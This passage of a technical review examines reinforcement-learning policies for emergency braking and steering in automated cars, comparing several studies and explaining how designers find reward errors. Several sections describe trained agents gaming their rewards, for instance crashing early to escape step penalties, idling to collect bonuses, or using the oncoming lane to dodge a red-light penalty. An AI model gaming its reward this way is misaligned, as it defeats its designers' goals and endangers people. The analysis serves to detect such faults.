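In the study by Wang and colleagues, the agent controls the middle of three vehicles in a line. The front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and the last does the same 0.8 seconds later, after receiving a radio warning. The agent starts to act after 0.5 seconds and chooses only how hard to brake or accelerate. Its reward penalises the squared closing speed of any collision, the risk of an imminent collision and jerky control, and includes a bonus if there is no crash.

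Full braking works badly here. Suppose the middle vehicle is travelling at 18 m/s and the other two at 20 m/s. The middle one brakes earlier than the vehicle behind it and slightly harder (7 m/s² against 6), so the vehicle behind closes in at an increasing speed. If the gap behind is 5 m, they collide at a closing speed of 4.8 m/s. If it is 10 m, the difference in speed has longer to grow, and they collide at 5.7 m/s. The larger gap therefore leads to a worse collision, with a squared closing speed of 33 rather than 23.

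Wang and colleagues tested four strategies on 10,000 random scenes, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s:

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Scenes with a collision | Average harm (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| SAC with fallback | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| PPO with fallback | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The second strategy, from earlier work by the same group, uses formulas to find the constant deceleration that minimises total harm. It is a much stronger baseline than those in the other studies because it already accounts for the vehicle behind. Learning to vary the braking reduced the harm by a further 42% to 43%.

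The trained agents had a collision rate of 59%, but they avoided nearly every avoidable crash. At 20 m/s, the front vehicle travels 33.3 m before it stops, while the last vehicle travels 16 m before it starts to brake and then another 33.3 m. If the two gaps add up to less than 16 m, there will be a collision whatever the middle vehicle does. Repeating this calculation over all the speeds and gaps in the test, and assuming that every value is equally likely, gives an unavoidable collision in about 56% of scenes.

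Most of the agents' advantage over constant braking comes from avoiding crashes. The number of scenes with a collision fell by about 30%, and the average harm in the remaining collisions fell by 17% with SAC and 19% with PPO. Some of the drop in average harm may come from a different mix of scenes, since the scenes with no escape include many of the tightest.

The fallback works by comparing two predictions. When the emergency warning arrives, the program calculates the harm from the best constant braking and simulates what the network would do. It uses the network only if the predicted harm is no higher. To test this safeguard, Wang and colleagues deliberately stopped training a PPO network early and ran it on 5,000 scenes:

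| | Best constant braking | Half-trained network alone | Network with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 85.3% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| Average harm (m²/s²) | 9.9 | 12.2 | 7.4 |

The half-trained network crashed less often than constant braking but caused 24% more harm, because its crashes were worse. With the fallback, a program that picks whichever of the two options it predicts will cause less harm, the car did better than with either method alone. This was almost guaranteed, because the program can make its predictions with the same equations that decide the outcome in the simulation. On a road, the predictions would depend on measured gaps and on data that other vehicles send about their brakes, so the program might pick the wrong option if the vehicle behind had worn tyres.

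The fallback result in this second test looks odd. Constant braking avoided a collision in 737 scenes, the network in 1,263, and the car with the fallback in 2,005. A program that chooses one of the two strategies for each scene could avoid a collision in at most 2,000, and probably fewer, since both strategies are likely to have succeeded in some of the same scenes. Perhaps the three methods didn't face exactly the same scenes, or the program could switch strategy partway through. The difference doesn't change the ranking, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

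The two algorithms also distributed the danger differently. In one scene, the middle vehicle had a 5 m gap in front and a 9 m gap behind. The PPO agent accelerated, then braked fully, which kept it further from the vehicle behind. The SAC agent slowed down for most of the scene and kept further from the vehicle in front. Both agents had the same reward, and their average harm in the large test was almost equal. Agents with similar average harm can therefore expose different people to risk.

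The 83% reduction from full braking is in squared closing speed, so it doesn't directly measure the reduction in risk of death, which in Joksch's formula rises with the fourth power of the change in velocity. Ten collisions at 3 m/s add up to the same harm as one at 9.5 m/s, but by that formula, with similar vehicles, the single collision carries ten times the combined risk of death of the other ten. The vehicles in the study weigh between 4.5 and 5.9 tonnes, so a formula for cars may not suit them. They also drive in a straight line and cannot steer, and the simulation has no pedestrians.

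### A car running a red light

Kim and colleagues trained agents for a different emergency. The car has just started across an intersection on a green light when another car runs the red at 60 km/h. The agent takes over one second before the collision and sets the speed and steering, again with DDPG. Its main input is lidar, with 36 distance readings from all around the car, over four successive scans.

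The researchers trained two agents. The first received a penalty equal to its own driver's injury score in a crash, and nothing otherwise. The second also received a reward for getting closer to the far side of the intersection. Each agent drove 30 runs in each of three scenes in the robot simulator V-REP. For comparison, 30 people drove each scene with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and a simple emergency brake stopped the car whenever it detected something within 3 m in front.

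According to Kim and colleagues, their agents' rate of avoiding collisions was 78.89% higher than the human drivers' and 84.70% higher than the emergency brake's. These figures could be percentage points, in which case the drivers avoided at most 21% of the crashes and the brake at most 15%. If they are relative increases, the drivers may have avoided up to 56% and the brake up to 54%. The statistical tests support a real difference in either case.

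The agents' average injury score was 8.92% of the human drivers' score and 6.25% of the emergency brake's. Fewer crashes could account for nearly all of the difference. If the human drivers crashed in 80% of runs and the agents in 7%, the agents' average would be about 9% of the human drivers' even if every crash was equally severe. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the agents' crashes were less severe.

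Neither the comparison with human drivers nor the one with the emergency brake is quite fair. The human drivers had ten minutes to get used to the controls and no warning that anything would happen, while the agents had trained on these three emergencies and always took over when a collision was coming. The emergency brake reacts late. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car can stop within 3 m only from speeds below about 25 km/h, and Kim and colleagues describe speeds of 10 to 50 km/h before the accident.

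The emergency brake avoided the car that ran the light in most runs. The problem was that another vehicle could then hit the stopped car in the intersection, for instance from behind. The first agent often had the same problem. The second agent tended to drive on and clear the intersection, and it did slightly better overall. The reward for reaching the other side has nothing to do with injury, but it made the car a little safer because it encouraged the agent to leave the intersection.

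This result depends on how the other traffic behaves. In the simulation, the other vehicles obey the lights and drive straight in their lanes. Most human drivers would brake for a car stopped in front of them. If the simulated vehicles don't, the simulation exaggerates the danger of stopping.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Agent and simulator | Reward | Baseline | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
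| Vakili and colleagues | DQN, CARLA | Injury, passenger risk, damage, progress | Policies aimed at efficiency or progress | Lower impact speeds; spares pedestrians and cyclists | No weights or counts |
| Qian and colleagues | DQN, CARLA | Based on maximin | Conventional DQN | More stable decisions; most respondents accept the outcome | Acceptance may not show support for maximin |
| Merola and colleagues | Double DQN, CARLA | Damage, speed, road following, distance | – | Avoids the other vehicle in most runs | Most crashes avoidable |
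| Porav and Newman | DDPG, CARLA | People counted, or injury risk | Straight braking | Severity reward lowers risk for pedestrians and occupants | One policy per reward |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO and SAC, own simulator | Closing speed, collision risk, smoothness, bonus for no crash | Full braking; best constant braking | 83% less harm than full braking | Straight line only; exact predictions |
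| Kim and colleagues | DDPG, V-REP | Own driver's injury, with or without progress | Human drivers; simple emergency brake | Far fewer collisions | Late emergency brake; unprepared drivers |

The best-supported finding, which appears in three different simulators, is that braking as hard as possible isn't always the safest response. Full braking led to the most harm in the three-vehicle tests, and stopping left the car exposed at the intersection with the red light. In CARLA, pedestrians and occupants were at lower risk when the car could also steer. Vakili and colleagues saw a related danger in their own agent's sudden stops. An agent can only learn this if it knows what is behind it, which the front camera in the maximin study doesn't show.

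In most of these studies, the benefit comes largely from avoiding crashes, and there is much less evidence about what agents do when they can't avoid one. The three-vehicle study is the exception, because its scenes are simple enough for researchers to calculate which crashes were unavoidable. But it has no pedestrians, so it can't show how an agent chooses between a pedestrian and someone in a car.

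The evidence for that choice is mainly Vakili and colleagues' description of side impacts at the intersection, which comes from one simulator and includes no counts. The evidence that a severity reward works better than counting people also comes from one simulator, with a single pair of trained policies. The three-vehicle study is consistent with that advantage. Its half-trained network had fewer collisions than constant braking but caused more harm, so counting collisions alone would have ranked the network too high.

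Porav and Newman, Wang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all scored their agents with the same kind of harm formula used in training. The agents learned to lower their harm scores in simulation. If the formula is wrong about a type of crash, an agent can score well in such crashes and still hurt people more than the baseline would.

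## Finding reward errors before trusting the policy

A designer can find some errors in a reward function with a few lines of arithmetic before training starts, but others show up only in the trained car's behaviour.

### A crash that ends the penalties

Many reward functions subtract a little at every step, for example to discourage delay. If the episode ends at the first collision, a crash also ends these penalties. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step for as long as it drives, and the discount factor is 0.99. Driving on forever then costs

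1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Any immediate crash with a penalty below 100 points therefore scores better than driving on indefinitely. In the parked-car example, hitting the pedestrian at 26 km/h has an expected penalty of 51 points, so an agent with an open road would score higher by hitting someone. The discounted penalties for driving on exceed 51 points after only 71 steps, or about 3.6 seconds at 20 steps a second.

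If the agent is learning to crash early to avoid the step penalty, episodes get shorter during training while the total reward rises. The designer can fix this by setting the crash penalty above c/(1 − γ), where c is the penalty per step and γ is the discount factor. With c = 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises that limit from 100 to 1,000, so a change to the discount factor can bring the fault back. A higher crash penalty also changes how much injuries count relative to everything else in the reward. It is safer to remove the step penalty, or to keep subtracting it after a crash until a fixed time limit.

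### Whether a trip is worth the risk

Now suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 100. If the probability of a crash is p, the average score for driving is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is above zero whenever p is below 1/11 (about 9%). A car that crashes on one trip in twelve would still score better by driving than by staying parked, even though the crash penalty looks large next to the trip bonus.

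Knox and colleagues convert this break-even point into a distance. Here, ten successful trips offset one crash. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash happens halfway through the next, the car needs to drive only 105 km per crash to break even.

### Eight checks on published reward functions

Both calculations can be part of a wider review. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks:

| Check | What to look for | Example in a crash reward |
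|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of its result | A penalty for steering, which discourages swerving |
| Preference order | A worse drive scores higher than a better one | Crashing beats staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving is worthwhile at too high a crash risk | Break-even at 1 crash in 11 trips |
| Loopholes | The trained car repeats bad behaviour that earns points | Driving in circles to collect progress points |
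| Missing terms | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Injuries in the car behind |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | Repair costs inside a general collision penalty |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until one agent drove well | Weights that suit only the training scenes |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits part of the problem | Missing weights, as in the 2025 DQN study |

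Failing any of the first four means that the reward function is wrong. The other four are warnings that it may be.

Knox and colleagues checked 19 papers and found that at least 13 used shaping, such as points for staying in the centre of the lane. They studied ten of the papers in detail, and for nine they could estimate the scores of three drives: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

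One of the seven reward functions came from the paper that introduced CARLA. It gives 1 point for every metre of progress and multiplies collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.00002. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 points and a parked car scores 0.

The other two reward functions ranked the drives correctly but allowed too much risk. The stricter one made driving worthwhile even at one crash per 1.02 km. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. All nine reward functions made driving worthwhile at a crash rate at least as high as that teenager's.

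These scores depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven reward functions that failed was designed for a racing game, where crashes matter less. But different assumptions are unlikely to close a gap as large as the one between 501 and 0.

By the same estimates, the invented trip reward is far off. A drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km, so with 10 km trips and a bonus of 10 points, the crash penalty would have to be about 2,000 points to require driving even that safe. Knox and colleagues estimate that a sober driver of the same age has a crash risk 37 times lower, and requiring that standard would take a penalty of about 75,000 points.

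Part of the problem is the trip bonus, which is equivalent to €10,000 per trip on the scale of the parked-car example, where 1 point is €1,000. If a trip is worth €20, the bonus should be 0.02 points. With a 100-point crash penalty, driving is then worthwhile only if the risk of a crash is below about 1 in 5,000 per trip. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, because terms in the same unit don't need weights.

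All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept this when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when the car's behaviour reveals that the designer misunderstood the goal. Otherwise, a reward tuned this way may suit one algorithm in one set of scenes and fail elsewhere.

Later researchers found similar problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* criticised designers for the way they combine conflicting aims and for ignoring the driving context. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argued that earlier safety terms were too simple for real traffic and proposed one based on risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) developed the preference check into a metric that compares a person's ranking of drives with the reward function's ranking. The metric can mislead if people's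 stated preferences differ from what they believe. This is a concern for crashes because people's answers change with how a survey frames the question.

### A car that stays parked

A realistic crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Early in training, an agent might crash on half its trips. If it got 10 points for a completed trip and −100 for a crash, it would average −45 and learn to stay parked. A skilled driver who crashed on 1% of trips would average 8.9, but an agent that stayed parked wouldn't get the practice it needs to become skilled. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the crash penalty gradually to its true value during training.

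In other cases, the reward function rewards the car for standing still. Delavari and colleagues list designs with a small bonus for every step without a collision. Suppose this bonus is 0.1 points, arrival earns 10 points and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. A car that stays parked forever collects 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. Driving to the destination also yields exactly 10 points, from the bonuses along the way plus the discounted arrival reward, however long the trip takes. Any risk of a crash therefore makes parking the better choice.

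In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a fault in a popular CARLA reward. The reward gave points for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light, so some agents learned to wait at green lights for the next red one. When the researchers trained with larger batches, the agent often failed to drive at all, because it could earn points for position and heading without moving.

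Their replacement gives points only for the percentage of the route completed, so the total can't exceed 100. Minor violations, such as speeding, reduce these points, and a collision ends the episode. With the larger batches, the new reward raised the average driving score from 2 to 38 out of 100, and the score reached 64 with much more training data. With the smaller batches, however, the average score was 21 with the new reward and 34 with the old one. Jaeger and colleagues warn that their reward may be harder to learn from with Q-learning methods than with PPO.

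The new reward also fails one of Knox and colleagues' checks. The penalty for a collision is only 1 point, apart from the lost progress, so that an agent early in training still has a reason to drive. A crash halfway along the route therefore scores about 49, while staying parked scores 0. A fatal collision scores the same as a scraped bumper at the same place. This reward may work well for learning to drive, but it would be a poor one for choosing between crashes.

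Some designers penalise standing still instead. The reward in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives −10 for stopping in the lane, the same as for a crash. If that applied to every stop, stopping for a pedestrian would be penalised as heavily as hitting her. Knox and colleagues examined another team's reward that avoids this problem by ending the episode with a penalty only if the car stands still with no obstacle or red light in front of it.

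The usual sign of a reward error is a high score with little distance travelled. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model scored six times as high as the final version on a speed measure, although 76% of its vehicles had stalled. Separate measurements of stalling and actual speed revealed the problem. The designer can then compare the agent's score with that of a simple program that drives competently, to find out whether the training or the reward function is at fault.

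### Hard braking and the car behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 60 km/h, 10 m apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. By then the gap has shrunk to 6 m and the rear car is 8 m/s faster. It hits the front car three quarters of a second later, at a closing speed of 29 km/h.

If the front car brakes half as hard, it avoids the rear-end collision but needs 35 m to stop instead of 17. Gentle braking therefore protects everyone when a pedestrian is 40 m ahead, while full braking causes a crash. If the pedestrian is only 20 m ahead, full braking is right, because by Joksch's formula the rear-end crash carries a risk of death of only about 0.03% for each occupant, far less than the pedestrian would face if the car braked gently.

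An agent that observes the car behind still can't learn this difference if its reward function leaves out that car's occupants. A penalty based on fault has the same effect, because the rear driver is usually blamed, so a crash reward should count injuries regardless of fault. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a racing agent with two penalties: one for collisions it causes, which grows with the square of the difference in velocity, and a fixed one for any contact with another car. Without the second, the agent might not be penalised when it is hit from behind.

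The fault is easy to miss if the simulator records only the number of collisions. Logging which part of the car was hit and how hard the car was braking makes it visible. Jaeger and colleagues found that rear-end collisions were one of their agent's two main failures in CARLA, in scenes where another car ran a red light. The fix is to add following cars with a range of gaps and reaction times to the training scenes, and to include them in both the state and the injury terms.

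### Exploiting faults in the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes unintended strategies that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a flawed environment. Fixing them requires a new reward or a better simulator, respectively, though the boundary between the two kinds isn't always clear.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, encountered both kinds when they trained driving agents against copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The cars first took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the researchers limited the tyres' grip. The agents also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by using the oncoming lane, because the simulator represented the light as a line across only the car's own lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. They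 suggest adding a penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

A simulated car may also switch from full left to full right steering in a single step. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) subtracted 2 points for this because it would otherwise have made their physical model car weave from side to side.

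The simulator's assumption that steering acts instantly changes the outcome in the version of the parked-car example with a 1.5 m gap. The simulated car steered one way and then back, moved 1.23 m sideways and missed the pedestrian by 8 cm. If a real car takes 0.1 seconds to build up its full sideways acceleration and another 0.1 seconds to lose it, it moves only 0.94 m sideways in the same time and hits her. The agent would then have learned a manoeuvre that works only in the simulator.

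A manoeuvre that a real car can't perform is a telltale sign of an error, so the designer should compare the trained car's accelerations and steering rates with a real car's limits. Fixing the simulator's physics is usually better than penalising such manoeuvres, because an agent may accept a 2-point penalty to avoid a crash that carries a 51-point penalty.

### A test procedure

After repairing the faults they can find, the designer still needs to test what the network learned. Six tests cover most of the problems so far:

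1. Sweep the weights. Train networks at several values for a death, plot which manoeuvre each one chooses, and compare the result with the switching point calculated by hand. In the parked-car example with its original risks, the choice should change at about €475,000. If it changes at €300,000, something in the training has altered the weights.

2. Change one morally irrelevant feature at a time. The car's choice should stay the same if the pedestrian's gender changes but her position and speed don't. If the whole scene is mirrored, the choice should be mirrored too. Even if nothing changes in 60 scenes, the true rate of changes could still be about 5%, and it takes about 300 scenes to bring that limit down to 1%. The same method can reveal that a network ignores something important. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines that mark where a car must give way, the cars' behaviour changed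 in only one of 63 scenes.

3. Hold out scenarios. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers have particular training scenes in mind, and that the same reward can produce bad behaviour in new ones. The test scenes should include easy ones, because in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed an error that a search for difficult scenes had ranked too low.

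4. Repeat the training with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's starting parameters and its random choices. Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their designs five times. With the original settings for the older reward, the average driving score was 22, with a standard deviation of 14. If one training run in five produces a dangerous policy, five runs will miss it 33% of the time and fourteen runs about 4% of the time.

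5. Compare the network with full braking in the same scenes, and record collisions in the same way for both. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which a learning program had found more driving failures than random testing. On a straight road, random testing found an average of 1.7 failures when the software inferred collisions from distances, and 6.2 when it also used collision sensors. The learning program found 6.15, so its advantage had come from the way the earlier study recorded collisions.

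6. Report injuries separately from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real measures of success apart from the training score. For a crash policy, these are the expected deaths, serious injuries and repair costs, listed separately for occupants, pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The designer should also calculate the injuries with a second risk curve that played no part in training.

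For the third test, another learning agent can search for hard scenes. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained an agent to crash into the car under test. Over 100 runs, the agent took an average of 22 seconds to hit a car with one avoidance system and 51 seconds to hit a car with another.

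For unavoidable crashes, this reward would need to change, because an agent that only tries to cause collisions will find many in which no manoeuvre helps. The agent should instead be rewarded for the difference between the harm the tested policy causes and the least harm any available manoeuvre would cause.

A testing agent's reward can also go wrong. Giamattei and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to control the vehicle in front of the car under test, rewarding it for getting close and much more for a collision. On two of three routes, the network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the third, it learned to move closer to the tested car but caused fewer collisions than random testing.

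### What more simulated crashes cannot reveal

Sisask et al. and Jaeger et al. assume that the car detects every nearby road user correctly, so a policy that passes all six tests can still contain a hidden error. In the parked-car example, the penalty for steering is 30 points whether or not the detected pedestrian is real. The penalty for braking straight is 51 points if the pedestrian is real, but zero if the sensors have mistaken a shadow for a person. Steering is the better choice only if at least 59% of such detections are real. A designer can add false and missed detections to the simulator, but needs road data to know how often they occur.

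A simulator can't validate its own injury model either. Testing a second risk curve can show how much the choice of manoeuvre depends on the formula, but only records of real injuries can show which curve is more accurate.

The reactions of other drivers are another source of error. Jaeger and colleagues tested driving programs in a second simulator, nuPlan, which can replay recorded traffic or let other cars react according to a simple formula. A program that followed the original human driver's path scored 93.5 out of 100 with replayed traffic but only 80.3 with reactive traffic. Their own agent's score fell only from 91.3 to 90.6. This is encouraging, but real drivers in an emergency may panic, freeze or swerve in ways that neither traffic setting includes.

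Agents that train only with copies of themselves have a related weakness. Sisask and colleagues found that their agents relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. When an agent met an oncoming car while passing another vehicle, both cars sometimes braked and stayed stopped because neither would give way. In a crash, a policy trained this way might swerve into the next lane and rely on the driver there to make room.

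### From the simulator to a vehicle

Testing a policy in a second simulator is a partial test of whether it will work on a road. Sisask and colleagues trained agents in a simple simulator and tested them in CARLA, where the cars respond differently to the controls. The agents made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random changes of up to 10% in the strength of the steering and acceleration. They could then drive the routes, but made many errors. The equivalent for a crash policy would be to vary tyre grip and brake delay during training.

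Sivashangaran and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on a simulated racetrack with 15 other cars, then transferred it to physical model cars. In one version the agent overtook the other cars, and in the second it drove against the traffic. The agent earned points for throttle, with no explicit penalty for a collision. A crash ended the episode, so the agent lost all its future points, up to 500 at full throttle with a discount factor of 0.99. This is the reverse of the early-crash problem, because each step earned points.

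The researchers then put the policies into a one-tenth-scale car without further training. Another model car approached it at an intersection from the right, head-on or from the left, and each method had ten trials per direction:

| Method | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Trained to overtake | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Trained against oncoming cars | 80% | 60% | 70% |

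A policy trained only in simulation steered a physical car away from many collisions, but how much better it was than the planner is less certain. In the side approaches, the 10-point advantage is a difference of one trial. In the head-on test, six successes against one would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Six against three would arise about 18% of the time, so training against oncoming cars may not have helped.

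Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the planner's poor head-on result to its computing time, which was 13.2 milliseconds compared with 0.2 for the network. At the test speed of 1 m/s, however, two approaching cars get only 2.6 cm closer in 13.2 milliseconds. The planner's simplified model of the car or its short look-ahead of ten steps may have mattered more.

The low speed also limits what the test shows about emergency manoeuvres. At 1 m/s, even a tight turn with a radius of half a metre requires a sideways acceleration of only 2 m/s², well below the 7 m/s² in the parked-car example. The agent controlled only throttle and steering and had no brake. The experiment included no pedestrians and its reward had no term for injury, so it did not test how the policy would choose whom to hit.

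## Replacing fixed weights with limits, priority orders or human judgements

The checks and tests so far assume that somebody has already assigned numbers to death, injury and damage. Some researchers try to avoid choosing those numbers by setting a maximum for harm, ranking harms in a fixed order, or training a network on people's judgements of particular crashes. All of these methods remove some weights from the reward function, but they still need a moral number or ranking.

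### Setting a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm out of the reward and adds it up separately as a cost. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, D(π) its expected discounted cost, and η the highest cost the designer will accept. The task is then:

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

The designer no longer has to decide how many euros an injury is worth, only how much injury is too much. But the usual training method, Lagrangian relaxation, combines the two quantities again:

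max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η)

λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The program raises λ while the policy's harm is above the limit and lowers it while the harm is below. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the harm, so λ is a reward weight like those in the weighted sum, except that the program adjusts it during training.

In the parked-car example, suppose the reward is the property damage alone, −1 for braking straight and −20 for steering, and the cost is the probability that someone dies or is seriously injured, 0.32 for braking straight and 0.055 for steering. The two manoeuvres score the same when 0.265λ = 19, which gives λ = 71.7, or €71,700 per death or serious injury.

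Suppose the limit is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the program adds 100 × (cost − limit) to λ after each round of training. At first the car brakes straight, and λ rises by 22 each round. After four rounds λ is 88 and the car steers. This brings the cost below the limit, so λ falls by 4.5 a round until it drops below 71.7, and the car goes back to braking straight and hitting the pedestrian. In the long run it hits her in 17% of crashes, which brings the average cost to exactly 0.1. Always steering would also meet the limit, but the best policy hits her as often as the limit allows because that saves on repairs.

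| Limit on the average probability of death or serious injury | How often the best policy hits the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never |
| 0.10 | 17% of crashes |
| 0.20 | 55% of crashes |
| 0.32 or more | Always |

No policy can meet the limit in the first row, because even steering has a cost of 0.055, so λ keeps growing until property no longer matters. A deep Q-network can't follow the mixed policies in the middle rows, since it always takes the manoeuvre with the highest Q-value. Whether it hits the pedestrian depends on whether λ is above or below 71.7 when training stops.

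A limit on average harm also lets the car concentrate harm on some people. Suppose that in half of the crashes steering costs only €4,000 more than braking straight, instead of €19,000. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy steers in about nine out of ten of these cheaper crashes and always hits the pedestrian when the parked car is expensive. λ settles at about 15, or €15,000 per death or serious injury. Nobody chose that price; it results from the mix of parked cars in the training scenes. Designers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each type of scene. They should also publish the final λ in euros, so readers can compare it with official values such as the British £271,000 for a serious injury.

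### Testing a limit on recorded traffic

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained an agent under such a limit. It uses a version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and a memory of earlier observations. The agent chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and conventional controllers steer and brake. Li and Okhrin trained it in the MetaDrive simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others.

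The harm formula and the three parts of the cost (average risk, inequality of risk and worst possible harm) come from Geisslinger and colleagues, and each part has a weight of 3.33. A second, "selfish" version counts only the risk to the agent's own car.

Li and Okhrin use prioritised replay because high costs are rare. Their version combines each transition's errors in predicted reward and predicted cost, giving more weight to the larger error. If the reward error is 1 and the cost error is 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the priority is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 4 = 3.4.

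The table gives the average risk to other road users in the test scenes:

| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Full method, own risk only | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| No prioritised replay, everyone's risk | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| No memory, everyone's risk | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Everyone's risk as a fixed penalty, no limit | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
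| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

With the full method, tightening the limit on everyone's risk made other people safer. At the tightest limit, their risk was 82% lower than with no ethical cost. This reduction was not due to the limit alone, because without prioritised replay, the agent with the tightest limit did no better than the one with a fixed penalty (0.165 against 0.158). Li and Okhrin also report only one version of the fixed penalty, and since λ is itself a weight, a larger penalty might have worked just as well.

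To their surprise, the agent trained on everyone's risk was often at lower risk itself than the selfish agent. They conclude that consideration for others also protects the car. That could be true in traffic, where a driver who leaves more room avoids collisions for both sides. But a constrained agent only has to keep the risk it was trained on below the limit, not minimise it. A limit of 0.6 also isn't equally strict for both agents, because it applies to two different sums. At a limit of 1.0, the selfish agent was at lower risk itself (0.025 against 0.031).

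The reward also still uses fixed weights. The agent gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. By the break-even test of Knox and colleagues, ignoring the smaller terms, driving would have a higher expected reward than staying parked even with a 62% chance of hitting a pedestrian, so only the separate limit discourages such driving.

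The scenes are mostly everyday traffic. In one, the full agent stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road while the other agents tried to squeeze past. In another, it gave way to a car that should have yielded, and two of the simpler agents crashed. These results are good evidence that a limit, together with the right replay method, can make ordinary driving more careful, but they are little evidence of which person a car would hit when it can't avoid a crash.

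### A maximum for each path

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that applies a risk limit to each path separately. At each time step, it samples many paths and sorts them into four levels of validity. A path is fully valid only if its risk stays below a maximum acceptable risk. The planner then picks the lowest-cost path from the best level that contains any. For example, it won't overtake a group of cyclists if doing so would exceed the maximum risk and it can stay behind them instead.

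The planner weighs risk, travel time and comfort when a valid path exists, and only risk when none does. In the parked-car example, a 10% limit on the risk of death or serious injury would rule out braking straight (32%) and leave steering (5.5%). Because the limit applies to each path, it would also prevent the car from hitting one pedestrian in six to save on repairs, which happens when the limit applies to the average.

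If the maximum were 5%, both manoeuvres would exceed it. The planner would have to fall back on its weighted risk cost, so the method helps least in the worst crashes. That cost also includes a discount for responsibility, which makes a road user's risk count for less if they broke a traffic rule. Somebody has to decide how large the discount should be for a pedestrian who steps out without looking. Geisslinger and colleagues only rule out a discount of 100%, and they left the responsibility principle out of their tests because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

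Those tests covered 2,000 scenes and compared the planner with one that minimised only its own car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner, while those to the car rose by a smaller amount. These results support the planner as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the maximum.

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the maximum risk and don't propose a value themselves. They suggest today's level of risk with human drivers as a first indication, though they expect people to demand much more from automated cars. If the maximum applies to each person separately, a 10% limit would allow a path that exposes ten people to a 9% risk each but rule out one that exposes a single person to an 11% risk, even though the first would injure about eight times as many people on average.

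### Priority orders

A lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A car with the order "death, serious injury, property" would compare the risks of death first, consider injuries only if those risks were equal, and consider repair costs only if the injury risks were equal too. This suits the German commission's rule that human life comes before property, and it needs no exchange rates between these harms.

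According to Li and Okhrin, a controller that Hong Wang and colleagues published in 2020 ranks road users by priority and lowers the collision risk for each in turn. It is a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. Ranking people is even stricter than ranking harms, because if pedestrians came first, the car would accept any danger to its occupants to reduce a pedestrian's risk even slightly.

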